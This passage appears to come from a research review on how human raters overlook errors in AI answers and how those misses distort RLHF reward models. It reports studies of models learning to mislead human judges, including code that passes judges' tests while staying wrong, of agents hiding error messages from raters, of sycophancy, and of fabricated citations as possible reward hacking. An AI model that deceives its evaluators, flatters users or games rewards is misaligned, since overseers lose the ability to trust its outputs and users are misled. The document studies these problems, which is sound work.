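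An answer's tone can help people judge it if the tone reflects how likely the answer is to be right. When the researchers reanalysed their data using only explanations whose tone matched the model's internal confidence, people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, a hidden instruction set the tone regardless of what the model knew, so the tone could only mislead raters.

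*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), an earlier study of people checking claims with a model's help, also found misplaced confidence. People who had help were on average more than 60 percent confident in their wrong judgments. Those who spent longer were hardly more accurate. The correlation between time and accuracy was 0.099, so time accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in accuracy. People may spend longer on harder claims, so this doesn't show that extra time is useless.

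### Noticing an error and accepting it anyway

Most of these studies record only whether someone objected. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of models that ask users clarifying questions, also asked people what they had noticed. Participants read responses in which one paragraph contained an error, and could agree with each paragraph or request changes. When the model hadn't asked any clarifying questions, they reported noticing the specific error in 50 percent of the faulty responses. In another 23 percent, they only suspected that something was wrong.

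Suspicion made almost no difference to what people did. They agreed with the faulty paragraph 92 percent of the time when they hadn't noticed anything, 90 percent when they had only a suspicion, and 24 percent when they said they had noticed the error. At these rates, people would accept about 58 of 100 faulty paragraphs. They would have had no suspicion about 25 of these, a vague suspicion about 21, and would have noticed the error in 12. (This is a rough estimate, because the agreement rates also include people who did get clarifying questions.)

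People may also overstate what they noticed when asked. They named the error in their request for changes in only 72 percent of the responses where they reported noticing it. Even so, the result fits Beucler and colleagues' finding that people who fall for a distorted question are slightly less confident than people who answer a sound one. Vague doubt seems fairly common, but on its own it rarely leads anyone to object.

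### Did the raters know better?

None of these studies gave people a knowledge check on the errors they had missed, so knowledge neglect in raters of model outputs can only be inferred. The inference is strongest for the physicians, who must have known the signs of a blood clot, and for the crowdworkers who overlooked inconsistencies with a text in front of them. It is weakest for Steyvers and colleagues' participants, whose answers show that they mostly didn't know the facts.

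A general knowledge test can't show whether someone who accepted a particular false statement knew that it was false. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of 24 students who solved problems with the help of overly agreeable chatbots, began with a five-question quiz on machine learning, which showed only that most of the students knew the basics. To learn whether a student recognized a specific error, researchers would need to test knowledge of the same fact or give the student a second look after a warning, as Braz and colleagues did in their code review experiment.

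### The six predictions

The results are compatible with the six predictions from laboratory research but hardly test them, because none of the researchers designed their study to do so.

1. Raters should miss near-miss substitutions more often than unrelated ones. The closest evidence is from *EduPanel*, where experts caught small errors in ratings about half as often as large ones. This points in the right direction, but a rating that is two points too high isn't the same as a word with a similar meaning. No study compared the two kinds of substitution directly.

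2. Raters should miss more errors in background clauses than in main claims. No study compared the two. *Is That Clear?* does suggest that context matters. When the model had asked a clarifying question, people named 23 percent of the errors adjacent to that question and 37 percent of the others. Perhaps people assumed that the model had got right whatever it had taken the trouble to ask about, but this doesn't show what happens with background clauses.

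3. Raters should catch fewer errors as errors become rarer. The physicians, who had errors in 22 percent of their drafts, missed more than the programmers, who had errors in most of the ChatGPT answers. But the two groups did such different work that the comparison means little. Biro et al. suspect that the many good drafts made the physicians less vigilant, as Medical Economics reports, but they didn't vary the number of bad ones. Studies that compare misses before and after RLHF can't settle this either, because they too compare different models.

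4. Paying for accurate ratings should help only a little. None of the studies varied pay for accuracy. Hosking and colleagues paid a fixed amount per pair, which is common in this kind of work and rewards speed. Their crowdworkers might have done better with a bonus for accuracy, so the low numbers of reported errors are no evidence for this prediction.

5. Experts should catch more errors in their own field but still miss some they could correct. The physicians' results support the second half, as long as one accepts that they knew the conditions they overlooked. The first half has less support. Neither Kabir and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues found that people who considered themselves more knowledgeable were significantly better judges. Both studies relied on people's ratings of their own knowledge, which is a much weaker measure than Cantor and Marsh's comparison of biologists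 with historians.

6. A search engine should help raters more with facts they don't know than with facts they fail to apply. Crowdworkers and programmers both missed errors despite having access to search, but neither study had a comparison group without it. The interviews with the programmers offer a hint. Seven of the 12 said they had searched for terms and concepts that were unfamiliar to them. This fits the idea that people search mainly when they know they have a gap in their knowledge.

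## What does a missed error do to preference data and the reward model?

When a rater misses an error, the only trace in the data is a preference label that may favor the faulty answer. The harm depends on how many raters miss the error and what else they like about that answer.

Take an illustrative example with invented numbers. Two answers explain the seasons. Answer A is correct. Answer B puts Christmas in Sydney in the middle of winter, but its style is slightly better. Raters who notice the mistake prefer A 95 percent of the time. Raters who don't notice it see two sound answers, one a little better written, and prefer A only 40 percent of the time. If d is the detection rate, the share of raters who prefer A is

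P(A) = 0.95d + 0.40(1 - d)

The reward model learns only from this mixture. With enough labels, its score gap converges to ln(P(A)/(1 - P(A))), the value at which the Bradley-Terry formula returns P(A).

| Detection rate | Raters who prefer A | Fitted lead of A over B | Chance that A wins a vote of five raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 | 99.9% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 0.73 | 80% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 0.15 | 57% |
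| 18.2% | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 10% | 45.5% | -0.18 | 42% |
| 0% | 40% | -0.41 | 32% |

The penalty for the error shrinks faster than the detection rate. When nobody notices the error, B leads by 0.41 points because of its style. Measured from that lead, the penalty is 3.35 points when everyone notices the error but only 1.14, about a third as much, when half do. When fewer than about 18 percent of raters notice, the penalty is smaller than B's style advantage, so the reward model scores the faulty answer higher.

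In the studies, programmers, physicians and other experts caught roughly a third to three fifths of the errors. At those rates, the reward model would score A, the correct answer, 0.34 to 0.99 higher than B, but a modest improvement in B's style could reverse that. For instance, if raters who missed the error preferred A only 20 percent of the time, 40 percent of raters would have to notice the error for the scores to be equal.

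The example leaves out false alarms, where a rater objects to something true in A and becomes more likely to prefer B. It also considers only one pair. A real reward model learns from many pairs at once, so the gap is better understood as the average penalty for errors of this kind.

### When do more votes help?

Developers can ask several raters to judge each pair and keep the majority's choice. If half of the raters notice the error, a vote of five raises A's chance of getting the label from 67.5 to 80 percent. If only a tenth notice, the vote lowers it from 45.5 to 42 percent, and with 101 raters it falls to about 18 percent. As with the students who classified blood cells, voting amplifies whichever choice most raters would make alone, so it makes the wrong label more likely unless most would choose the correct answer. Training on every vote separately avoids the amplification, but then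 extra votes only give a more precise estimate of the 67.5 or 45.5 percent.

These figures assume that every rater has the same independent chance of noticing any error. But some errors are much harder to notice than others, as the Moses and Nixon examples show. Suppose raters catch half of the errors on average because they all notice the easy half and all miss the hard half. A then wins the vote 99.9 percent of the time on the easy errors and 32 percent on the hard ones, for an average of 66 percent, slightly worse than a single rater's 67.5. The average detection rate is therefore not enough to tell whether extra votes would help.

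Raters may also make the same mistakes because they share instructions, deadlines and working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, use a similar mixture formula to explore the hypothesis that stress shifts raters' preferences. They estimate the effect of shared conditions with a standard formula from survey statistics. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, they count as only about 48 independent raters. The 0.1 is illustrative, since researchers haven't measured this correlation for RLHF. Correlation makes the average less precise, but their argument doesn't depend on it, because a tilt that raters share stays in the average even if they all work independently.

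Agreement among raters also can't reveal that they missed the same error. If a share p of raters prefers A, two randomly chosen raters agree with probability p² + (1 - p)², which is the same for p and 1 - p. If 90 percent of raters prefer the correct answer because they noticed the error in the other one, two raters will agree 82 percent of the time. If nobody noticed the error and 90 percent prefer the faulty answer for its style, two raters will still agree 82 percent of the time, so telling the cases apart requires knowing which answer is wrong.

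### Random noise and shared misses

Missed errors affect the reward model differently from random noise, such as occasional misclicks, though engineers often treat bad labels as random. Random noise also weakens the model. In the example, flipping 31 percent of fully informed labels at random would reduce A's lead to 0.73, as much as missing half of the errors does. But random flips can't put B ahead unless they affect more than half of the labels. Random flips also shrink every gap in the dataset, including those due to style, whereas missed errors shrink only the penalty for errors and so make style count for more relative to accuracy.

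Averaging ratings removes some errors but not others. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, analysed PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a request. They looked for pairs of requests that asked for the same thing in different words. On two requests about finding weaknesses in an app, 22 percent of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost equal, at 48.2 and 49.3, because some raters had moved up and others down. On two requests about overriding a nuclear reactor's controls, 24 percent gave scores more than 30 points apart, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Averaging about 90 raters removed the inconsistency in the first case but left a 15-point shift in the second. However, a single researcher judged which requests were equivalent, and the wording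 of the reactor requests may have differed in ways that matter.

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that less consistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings. The less consistent half averaged 13.2 points lower, and the correlation between inconsistency and average rating was -0.65. They measured inconsistency by comparing how much each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random selections of the same person's scores varied. Requests within a theme differ in severity, though, so a rater who carefully separates mild requests from serious ones will also have scores that vary more, and perhaps a lower average.

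They report that removing the less consistent raters changes the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests when five people vote. That figure may be too high, because it may add together two separate counts. In their detailed results, 17 verdicts change when only the more consistent raters vote and 11 change when only the less consistent ones do, which together make 18.7 percent of 150 requests. If the reported figure is that sum, removing the less consistent raters changes only about 11 percent of verdicts. The raters also judged requests rather than pairs of answers, so the results don't show that preference labels lean towards faulty answers. They do show that the standard assumption that inconsistent raters scatter evenly around the right value can fail in real data.

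Software that looks for bad labels works best on isolated mistakes. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran one such program on five preference datasets. It flagged 3.6 percent of the labels in HelpSteer, 39 percent in HH-RLHF (a large public dataset from Anthropic) and 48 percent in SHP. A flagged label isn't necessarily wrong, because reasonable people disagree about close pairs. Pan and colleagues argue that the chance of a bad label depends on the item, and they propose a training method that leaves out labels conflicting with those on similar examples. This should help when a few raters miss an error that most people catch. If most raters miss it, the labels from the few who caught it conflict with the rest, and the method could remove them.

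### Swapped choices and swapped labels

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports three experiments on raters, AI judges and reward models. In the first, 50 people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After ten of these choices, a new page showed them an answer labeled as the one they had selected and asked them to explain why it was better. In four of the ten cases, it was actually the answer they had rejected. Participants failed to point out 91 percent of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 pointed out none.

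Their explanations suggest that some remembered more than they reported. In 69 cases, the explanation fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, even though a different one was on the screen. In 42 cases, it fitted the swapped answer, and in 71 it was too vague to tell. One participant had chosen an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped answer called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

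The 91 percent figure doesn't measure how many embedded errors raters miss. Noticing a swap required people to remember which of two unfamiliar texts they had just picked, while catching an embedded error requires a rater to compare a claim with something they know. The swaps also didn't create any bad preference labels, because people had already made their choices when the wrong answer appeared. But the result does suggest that a written explanation is weak evidence that a rater examined the answer, since people wrote explanations for answers they had rejected moments before.

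Wu then tried a similar manipulation on fifteen language models acting as judges. After each model chose between two answers, Wu calmly told it that it had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and 33 percent. The models could still see their earlier reasoning, which made the claim easy to spot as false. When the first reply contained only the choice, without reasoning, four models accepted the claim significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose the most, from 1.5 to 51.7 percent, but six models still rejected the claim almost every time.

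Social pressure had a much stronger effect. Wu correctly named the model's choice, said the other answer was much better, and asked the model to reconsider. The median rate of giving in was 91.4 percent across the thirteen models with usable data. These included GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are well behind current models. Giving in to a user is a different failure from overlooking an error, though both can produce a wrong label.

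The third experiment bears most directly on missed errors. Wu trained reward models of two sizes, 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF after randomly swapping up to half of the labels. Both sizes are small by current standards. Wu measured each model's margin, the average amount by which it scored the preferred answer above the rejected one on test pairs. The smaller model's margin fell by half when 16.3 percent of the labels were swapped, and the larger model's fell by half at 32.6 percent.

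Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer got the higher score, fell much less. In the smaller model, it dropped by 0.9 percentage points with 10 percent of labels swapped, 2.5 points with 20 percent, and 4.5 points with 30 percent. Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged, which is reasonable for the 0.9-point drop but understates the 4.5-point drop. The model started only about 17 points above guessing, so it lost about a quarter of that lead.

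The worked example helps explain why label errors reduce the margin more than accuracy. Randomly swapping 16.3 percent of fully informed labels would cut A's lead from 2.94 to 1.41, but A would still be ahead. Accuracy measures only which answer is ahead, so a developer who checks accuracy alone could overlook a large loss in how strongly the reward model prefers good answers.

Missed errors would be even harder to detect this way. Wu left the test labels unchanged, so they could reveal some of the damage. But developers often test a reward model on labels from the same raters who supplied the training data, and those labels contain the same misses. A reward model that scores a well-written faulty answer above a correct one would then be counted as accurate, because it agrees with the raters.

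Wu also compared different ways of choosing which 30 percent of labels to swap. Swapping the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, and the smaller model then ranked 40 percent of test pairs differently from a model trained on the original labels. That figure was 23 percent when the pairs with the largest margins were swapped and 20 percent when the swaps were random. The extra damage came from bad labels falling on close pairs. Wu concludes more broadly that structured corruption is far more damaging than random noise, but swapping the clearest pairs is also structured, and it did little more harm than random swaps. Two good answers that differ in one wrong detail probably form a close pair, so missed errors may fall where wrong labels do the most damage.

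### The reward model can miss errors too

Even perfect labels wouldn't guarantee a good reward model, because the model has to detect errors itself when it scores new answers. If it can't, it will rely on features that are easier to measure. After Wu swapped half of the labels, they carried no information about quality, but the smaller model's scores still tended to rise with the length of the answer.

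RM-Bench tests whether reward models prefer better content even when the style favours the worse answer. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for a range of mostly older or small models. One of them, SteerLM-RM-70B, agreed with the correct preference 88.8 percent of the time on RewardBench, a more general test, but only 52.5 percent on RM-Bench, barely better than guessing. The paper's own model scored 86.1 percent on RewardBench and 76.1 percent on RM-Bench. Such results can't show whether a reward model favours style because raters missed errors or because the model couldn't recognize the errors itself.

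Tests with planted errors may also make reward models look better than they are. For its test of factual accuracy, *RewardBench 2* (2025) compared errors that models made naturally with errors they made on instruction. Reward models had the most trouble when all the errors were natural, though the difference wasn't clear-cut. Two language models decided which answers were accurate, so the test may have missed the hardest errors.

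To focus reward models on the differences that matter, Chen and colleagues train a model to list the differences between two answers and mark each one as material or immaterial before picking a winner. For training examples, they had a larger model write such analyses for about 109,000 labelled pairs, and kept only those that reached the same verdict as the original label. This filter removes many bad analyses, but if the raters had missed the mistake about Sydney and preferred B, it would also discard any analysis that found the mistake and chose A.

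### Can developers correct for what raters overlook?

If developers knew what raters had overlooked, they could interpret the labels accordingly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) develops a theory of this for raters who see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an AI agent has to install two pieces of software, and the rater sees only a log of messages. The second installation fails in two different runs. The log of one run contains the error message, but in the other run the agent used a command that hides error messages. A rater who sees no message may assume that the agent never tried the second installation, and so prefer the run with the hidden failure.

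In this theory, raters work out what probably happened and choose according to how good they believe it was, so standard RLHF learns the believed value instead of the true one. Lang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the policy that looks best to raters must do at least one of two things compared with the truly best policy: lead raters to overestimate its work more, or sacrifice real value so that they underestimate its work less. It could do the second by filling the log with details raters would rather not read.

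When messages are hidden, the rater lacks information, but a rater who overlooks the mistake about Sydney has the whole sentence on the screen. Lang and Forré (2025) cover both situations in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They describe an output by its features, such as whether it is correct. To model the rater's score, they multiply how strongly the rater believes each feature is present by how much the rater values it, then add the results. The rater's beliefs can be wrong because some information is hidden or because the rater sees everything but misjudges it. The paper's example of misjudgment is a mathematical proof the rater lacks the skill to check.

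Knowledge neglect fits the same formula. A rater may care a great deal about accuracy and still score the answer about Sydney highly because they believe it contains no false claim. But unprocessed information is harder to model than missing information, since the same rater might notice the error one day and miss it on another.

In the worked example, a correction is possible if developers know two more numbers. Suppose tests with planted errors show that half of the raters notice, and similar pairs without errors show that raters prefer A 40 percent of the time on style alone. The share of noticing raters who prefer A is then

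(P(A) - 0.40(1 - d))/d = (0.675 - 0.20)/0.5 = 0.95

If we don't know the detection rate, 67.5 percent could equally mean that everyone noticed the error and many didn't mind it. The correction also becomes less reliable when few raters notice the error. At a detection rate of 10 percent, a two-point mistake in measuring P(A) changes the result by 20 points. If nobody notices, the labels contain no information about how much raters would have minded.

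Lang and colleagues prove a more general version of this limit. Even if developers know exactly what raters believe, some differences in what raters value may not affect their choices. For example, a successful installation looks the same in the log whether or not the agent used the command that hides errors, so developers can't tell from the choices whether raters would object to the command. Taking the rater's beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three of four small simulations, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

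### When does training amplify the bias?

Raters' bias doesn't always grow in training. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derive a condition under which it does, where sycophancy means agreeing with a user's false belief. They compare pairs of answers in which one agrees with the belief and the other corrects it. For each pair, they convert the probability P that raters prefer the agreeing answer to log-odds, ln(P/(1 - P)), and then average over all pairs. If the average is above zero, the reward model gives agreeing answers higher scores on average, and mild optimization against those scores makes agreement more common. This assumes unlimited data and raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the formula fits less well, the average must be further above zero to guarantee the same result.

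Mild optimization can make agreement less common even when raters prefer the agreeing answer in most comparisons. Suppose they prefer it 60 percent of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1 percent of the time in the tenth, perhaps because the false belief there is dangerous. They choose the agreeing answer in 54 percent of all comparisons, but the strong rejection in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preferences in the other nine. The average log-odds are therefore about -0.09, so mild optimization reduces agreement.

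The same algebra works for any yes-or-no property of an answer, including whether it contains an embedded error. In the worked example, the faulty answer has log-odds of 0.41 when nobody notices the error and -2.94 when everyone does. If the data contain only these two kinds of pair, the average log-odds are above zero only if more than 88 percent of the pairs have an error that nobody notices, so a few conspicuous errors can outweigh many hidden ones. But this protects against hidden errors only if the reward model treats both kinds alike. If it can distinguish them, it can learn to penalize the errors raters notice and score the others by their style.

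Under stronger optimization, average scores matter less, and a few faulty answers with exceptionally high scores can make errors more common. If the starting model almost never makes a certain error, training has little to amplify.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreeing with the user. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets, agreement rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

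This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it concerns a different bias. Raters who overlook nothing may still reward agreement because it seems supportive or because they hold the same false belief. To apply the condition to embedded errors, researchers would need raters' choices on many pairs of answers that differ by one known error, including errors that hardly anyone notices.

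## Does training on such feedback make the remaining errors harder to notice?

In theory, it does. The reward model penalizes errors that raters notice more heavily than errors they miss, so training against it removes mostly noticeable errors. The remaining errors are then harder to notice on average, even if there are fewer of them. The experimental evidence is weaker than this argument. The best-known experiment found a large effect on human judges, but its training set-up had serious flaws, and newer studies test only parts of the idea.

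### A worked example of selection

Suppose 70 percent of a policy's answers are correct, 15 percent contain an obvious error and 15 percent contain a subtle error. Correct answers score 0, those with an obvious error score -2.94 and those with a subtle error score +0.18. The last two scores come from the previous section's example of a faulty answer with slightly better style, which scored -2.94 when every rater noticed the error and +0.18 when only a tenth did.

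The best compromise between a higher average score and the penalty for moving away from the old policy has a simple form, which *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) also uses:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward/λ)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller λ lets training change the policy more. At λ = 0.5, the formula multiplies the share of correct answers by 1, the share of obvious errors by 0.003 and the share of subtle errors by 1.43. Rescaling the resulting shares to total 100 percent gives the third row of the table.

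| Policy | Correct | Obvious error | Subtle error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 15% | 15% |
| After training, λ = 1 | 78.9% | 0.9% | 20.2% |
| After training, λ = 0.5 | 76.5% | under 0.1% | 23.5% |
| After training, λ = 0.2 | 65.5% | 0% | 34.5% |
| After training, λ = 0.1 | 43.5% | 0% | 56.5% |

At λ = 0.5, total errors fall from 30 to 23.5 percent, but subtle errors rise from 15 to 23.5 percent. Raters who catch every obvious error and a tenth of the subtle ones would report errors in 16.5 percent of answers before training and 2.4 percent afterwards. They would think errors had almost disappeared, when errors would still be nearly four fifths as common as before.

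This can happen without any intent to deceive. The formula includes nothing about what raters know, and subtle errors become more common only because they score well. When λ is below about 0.26, the small lead of 0.18 points has such a large effect that the policy makes more errors in total than it did before training.

Picking the highest-scoring of several answers, as Shapira and colleagues did in their test, can also favour subtle errors. In the example, picking from four answers would select a subtle error 48 percent of the time, because one among the four is enough to win. This figure exaggerates the danger, since real scores vary a lot within each kind of answer, and that variation would often outweigh a lead of 0.18.

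### What the example assumes

Subtle errors become more common here only because they come with better style. If style were equal, a subtle error that a tenth of raters notice would score -0.18, and subtle errors would fall slightly, from 15 to 13 percent, but nearly all the remaining errors would still be subtle. So the claim that the remaining errors become harder to notice needs weaker assumptions than the claim that subtle errors become more common.

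Both claims hold only if the reward model scores the two kinds of error differently. If it gave both their average score, -1.38, training would reduce all errors to 2.6 percent, and half of those would still be obvious.

The formula also assumes that probability can move freely between kinds of answer, so that the policy can change one behavior without affecting any other. In a real model, learning to avoid obvious errors may also reduce subtle ones, for instance by making the model more careful with dates. Developers also use verifiable rewards, which can penalize an error that every rater missed.

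### An experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained one small model to answer questions about long texts and another to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

For the reading questions, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 people hired through the freelance platform Upwork, many of them teachers, writers or editors. They could read the text and had three minutes to decide which answer was right, earning $3 for a correct judgment and $1.50 for a wrong one. For the programs, ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes and could run their own tests. They earned $1 to $9 per program, depending on whether they were right and how sure they were.

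Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the reading questions. One learned from people's judgments of similar arguments, and the other from the preferences of visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. This imitated the human judges, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

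| Task and source of reward | Misses before RLHF | Misses after RLHF | All wrong judgments before | All wrong judgments after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Judges approved 6 to 14 percentage points more outputs after RLHF, but the models' accuracy hardly changed. The miss rates cover only questions that the model got wrong before and after training, so a shift towards harder questions can't explain the increase. Less effort doesn't explain it either, because judges used the full three minutes on the reading questions in both cases and spent slightly longer on programs written after RLHF.

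A greater willingness to approve answers can't by itself explain the judges' 58.5 percent error rate in the first row of the table. About half of the answers were correct, so a judge who approved everything would have been wrong only about half the time.

The models' wrong outputs looked better after RLHF. The reading model invented quotations and statistics both before and after training, but judges found the later ones more convincing. Before RLHF, it also sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, which made the error easier to notice. Faulty programs the coding model wrote before RLHF typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while some it wrote afterward passed every test the judges tried. One of these passed only 26.8 percent of the dataset's own tests, whereas the earlier program for the same problem passed 58.3 percent but failed a judge's first test.

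When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and missed errors rose much less. This suggests that the flawed rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

These weren't embedded errors in the strict sense, because the main answer was wrong. Knowledge neglect also probably played only a small part. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (very roughly 3,800 words), which most people would need about fifteen minutes to read. Judges had three minutes and had to rely heavily on the model's argument, so lack of time is the more likely cause of their misses on the reading questions.

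### Flaws in the training set-up

Wen and colleagues presented their result as a product of a standard RLHF pipeline. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, posted on the forum LessWrong in December 2025 and later published in the blog track of ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference.

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment, but when they reran the training for the reading questions, the model gave the same letter, always A or always B, about 98 percent of the time. They found that the code cut each text down to a short opening passage before showing it to the policy. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and it judged that 88.6 percent of the training questions and 86.4 percent of the validation questions could no longer be answered. The policy therefore usually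 couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model, which scored answers without seeing any of the text, couldn't check them against it. Arguing more persuasively was almost the only way left for the policy to earn a higher score.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full text. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer inputs, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during RLHF, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50 percent.

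They repeated only the training with Chatbot Arena preferences, not the human study, the version with the other reward model, or the programming experiment. They also found that the code cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read code. But they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect on programs.

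Wen and colleagues replied that the limits were part of the design. They argued that people with little time can't check every answer against a long article, so a reward model without the article imitates realistic supervision. They also said that shortened inputs are common in popular training software, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may face the same problem. The appendix to their paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the article, but the main paper never discusses this omission or mentions that the policy saw only shortened articles.

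The reply is somewhat persuasive about the reward model, because raters often judge answers without reading the sources. It is much less persuasive about the policy, because a developer who wants correct answers about a document would normally let the model read it.

But the corrected model still got 28 percent of the questions wrong, and nobody tested how often people missed those errors, so we don't know whether they stayed easy to notice. In the worked example, the remaining errors become subtler even as accuracy rises.

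Chandna and colleagues also overstate their case when they attribute the original problem entirely to the missing text. In another run, they kept the newer model and the reasoning step but removed the full text again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose while accuracy fell, so something else they had changed must have mattered. Their test also counts the problem only when accuracy falls, so it would miss a model that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at chance.

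The human study still shows that people miss more errors after a model trains against a reward that can't detect whether answers are true, but not that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The increase of about 24 percentage points on reading questions is probably larger than a well-run pipeline would produce. The programming result is more convincing. The reward tested only simple cases, as the judges did, and programs written after training passed the judges' checks more often but were not correct more often.

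### Tests on newer models

Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, studied errors much more like the one about Christmas in Sydney. They asked an 8-billion-parameter model to describe images in detail, picked out sentences with a false detail, and had ten people judge whether each sentence matched its image. The judges caught 70 percent of the original model's errors, but 60 percent of its errors after reinforcement learning. Because the judges could see the image, they usually didn't need outside knowledge.

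This experiment rewarded the model only for correct answers, with no human approval involved. Training removed 58 percent of the model's mistakes on test questions about errors that people usually spot, compared with 36 percent on questions about errors that people often miss. Remaining errors can therefore become harder to notice even when the reward depends on correctness, so if raters miss a larger share of errors after training, that alone doesn't show that their feedback was the cause.

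Pang and colleagues also trained a version with a larger penalty for mistakes on questions that people had found hard to judge. People caught 77.2 percent of its errors. The study was small and didn't report false alarms. Only about one sentence in eleven was correct, so people who objected to nearly everything would have scored well. The prompt also told the model to make bold guesses about unclear details, which ordinary users rarely ask for.

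*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) followed two open models, Tulu3.1-8B and OLMo2-7B, through each stage of training. Three language models judged whether answers to mathematics and general-knowledge questions were correct. They showed moderate agreement with 19 students who judged some of the same answers.

The researchers sorted wrong answers by whether raters could spot the mistake without an explanation, then measured how often raters rejected each kind when an explanation was included. Rejection rates fell during preference training in 14 of 16 comparisons, which covered two models, four sets of questions and both kinds of wrong answer. On school mathematics problems, for example, raters rejected 71.7 percent of Tulu's less obvious mistakes before preference training and 60.2 percent after it. By the end of all training, rates were still lower than before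 preference training in 12 of the 16 comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers look more convincing. But after this training, raters also accepted more correct answers, and the overall score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, rose in six of the eight combinations of model and question set. This looks more like a change in response bias, as between Ben and Ana, than a loss of sensitivity. The models also answered more questions correctly after training, so their remaining mistakes were probably on harder questions. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing the same questions.

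Raters were less likely to keep rejecting a wrong answer when the explanation came from a more capable model. When they had spotted a wrong answer to a general-knowledge question without seeing an explanation, they still rejected it 84 percent of the time after reading OLMo2-7B's explanation, but only 27.5 percent of the time after reading DeepSeek-V3's. The method may account for some of this drop, because raters could reason before deciding only when there was no explanation. The models also differ in size, data and many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of training on feedback.

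An invented citation looks fine until someone checks it. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve versions of open models from different stages of training. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8 percent in models with only the initial training and 56.7 percent in those with later training. A simple scoring model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations, scored the later models' answers higher 86 percent of the time. A rater who counts sources without opening them might also prefer those answers.

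This doesn't establish that feedback caused the fabrication. Later training also teaches models to follow instructions, and a model that attempts more citations has more chances to invent them. Naboulsi had predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, but it didn't. The study's answer to the question in its title is "possibly, but not proven".

None of these three studies compared how often people miss a leading late-2026 model's errors before and after the model's feedback training. Outsiders could hardly run that test, because they would need access to the version from before the training.

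### Feedback from users

The clearest case in a deployed product involves users' feedback. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had held flattery in check. Its earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. These are OpenAI's own explanations, and it hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

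Before release, OpenAI tested the model partly on the same kind of approval it had used for training, a weakness similar to testing a reward model on labels from its own raters. Users in a small trial liked the new version, and the standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released it.

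Users who click a thumbs-up have no instructions to check facts, often asked because they didn't know the answer, and may enjoy hearing that they are right. Paid raters usually have guidelines and no personal stake in the conversation, so user feedback seems more likely to reward flattery. Both groups can miss a false detail in a pleasant answer. Flattery is a different fault from an embedded error, and many users noticed the flattery within days.

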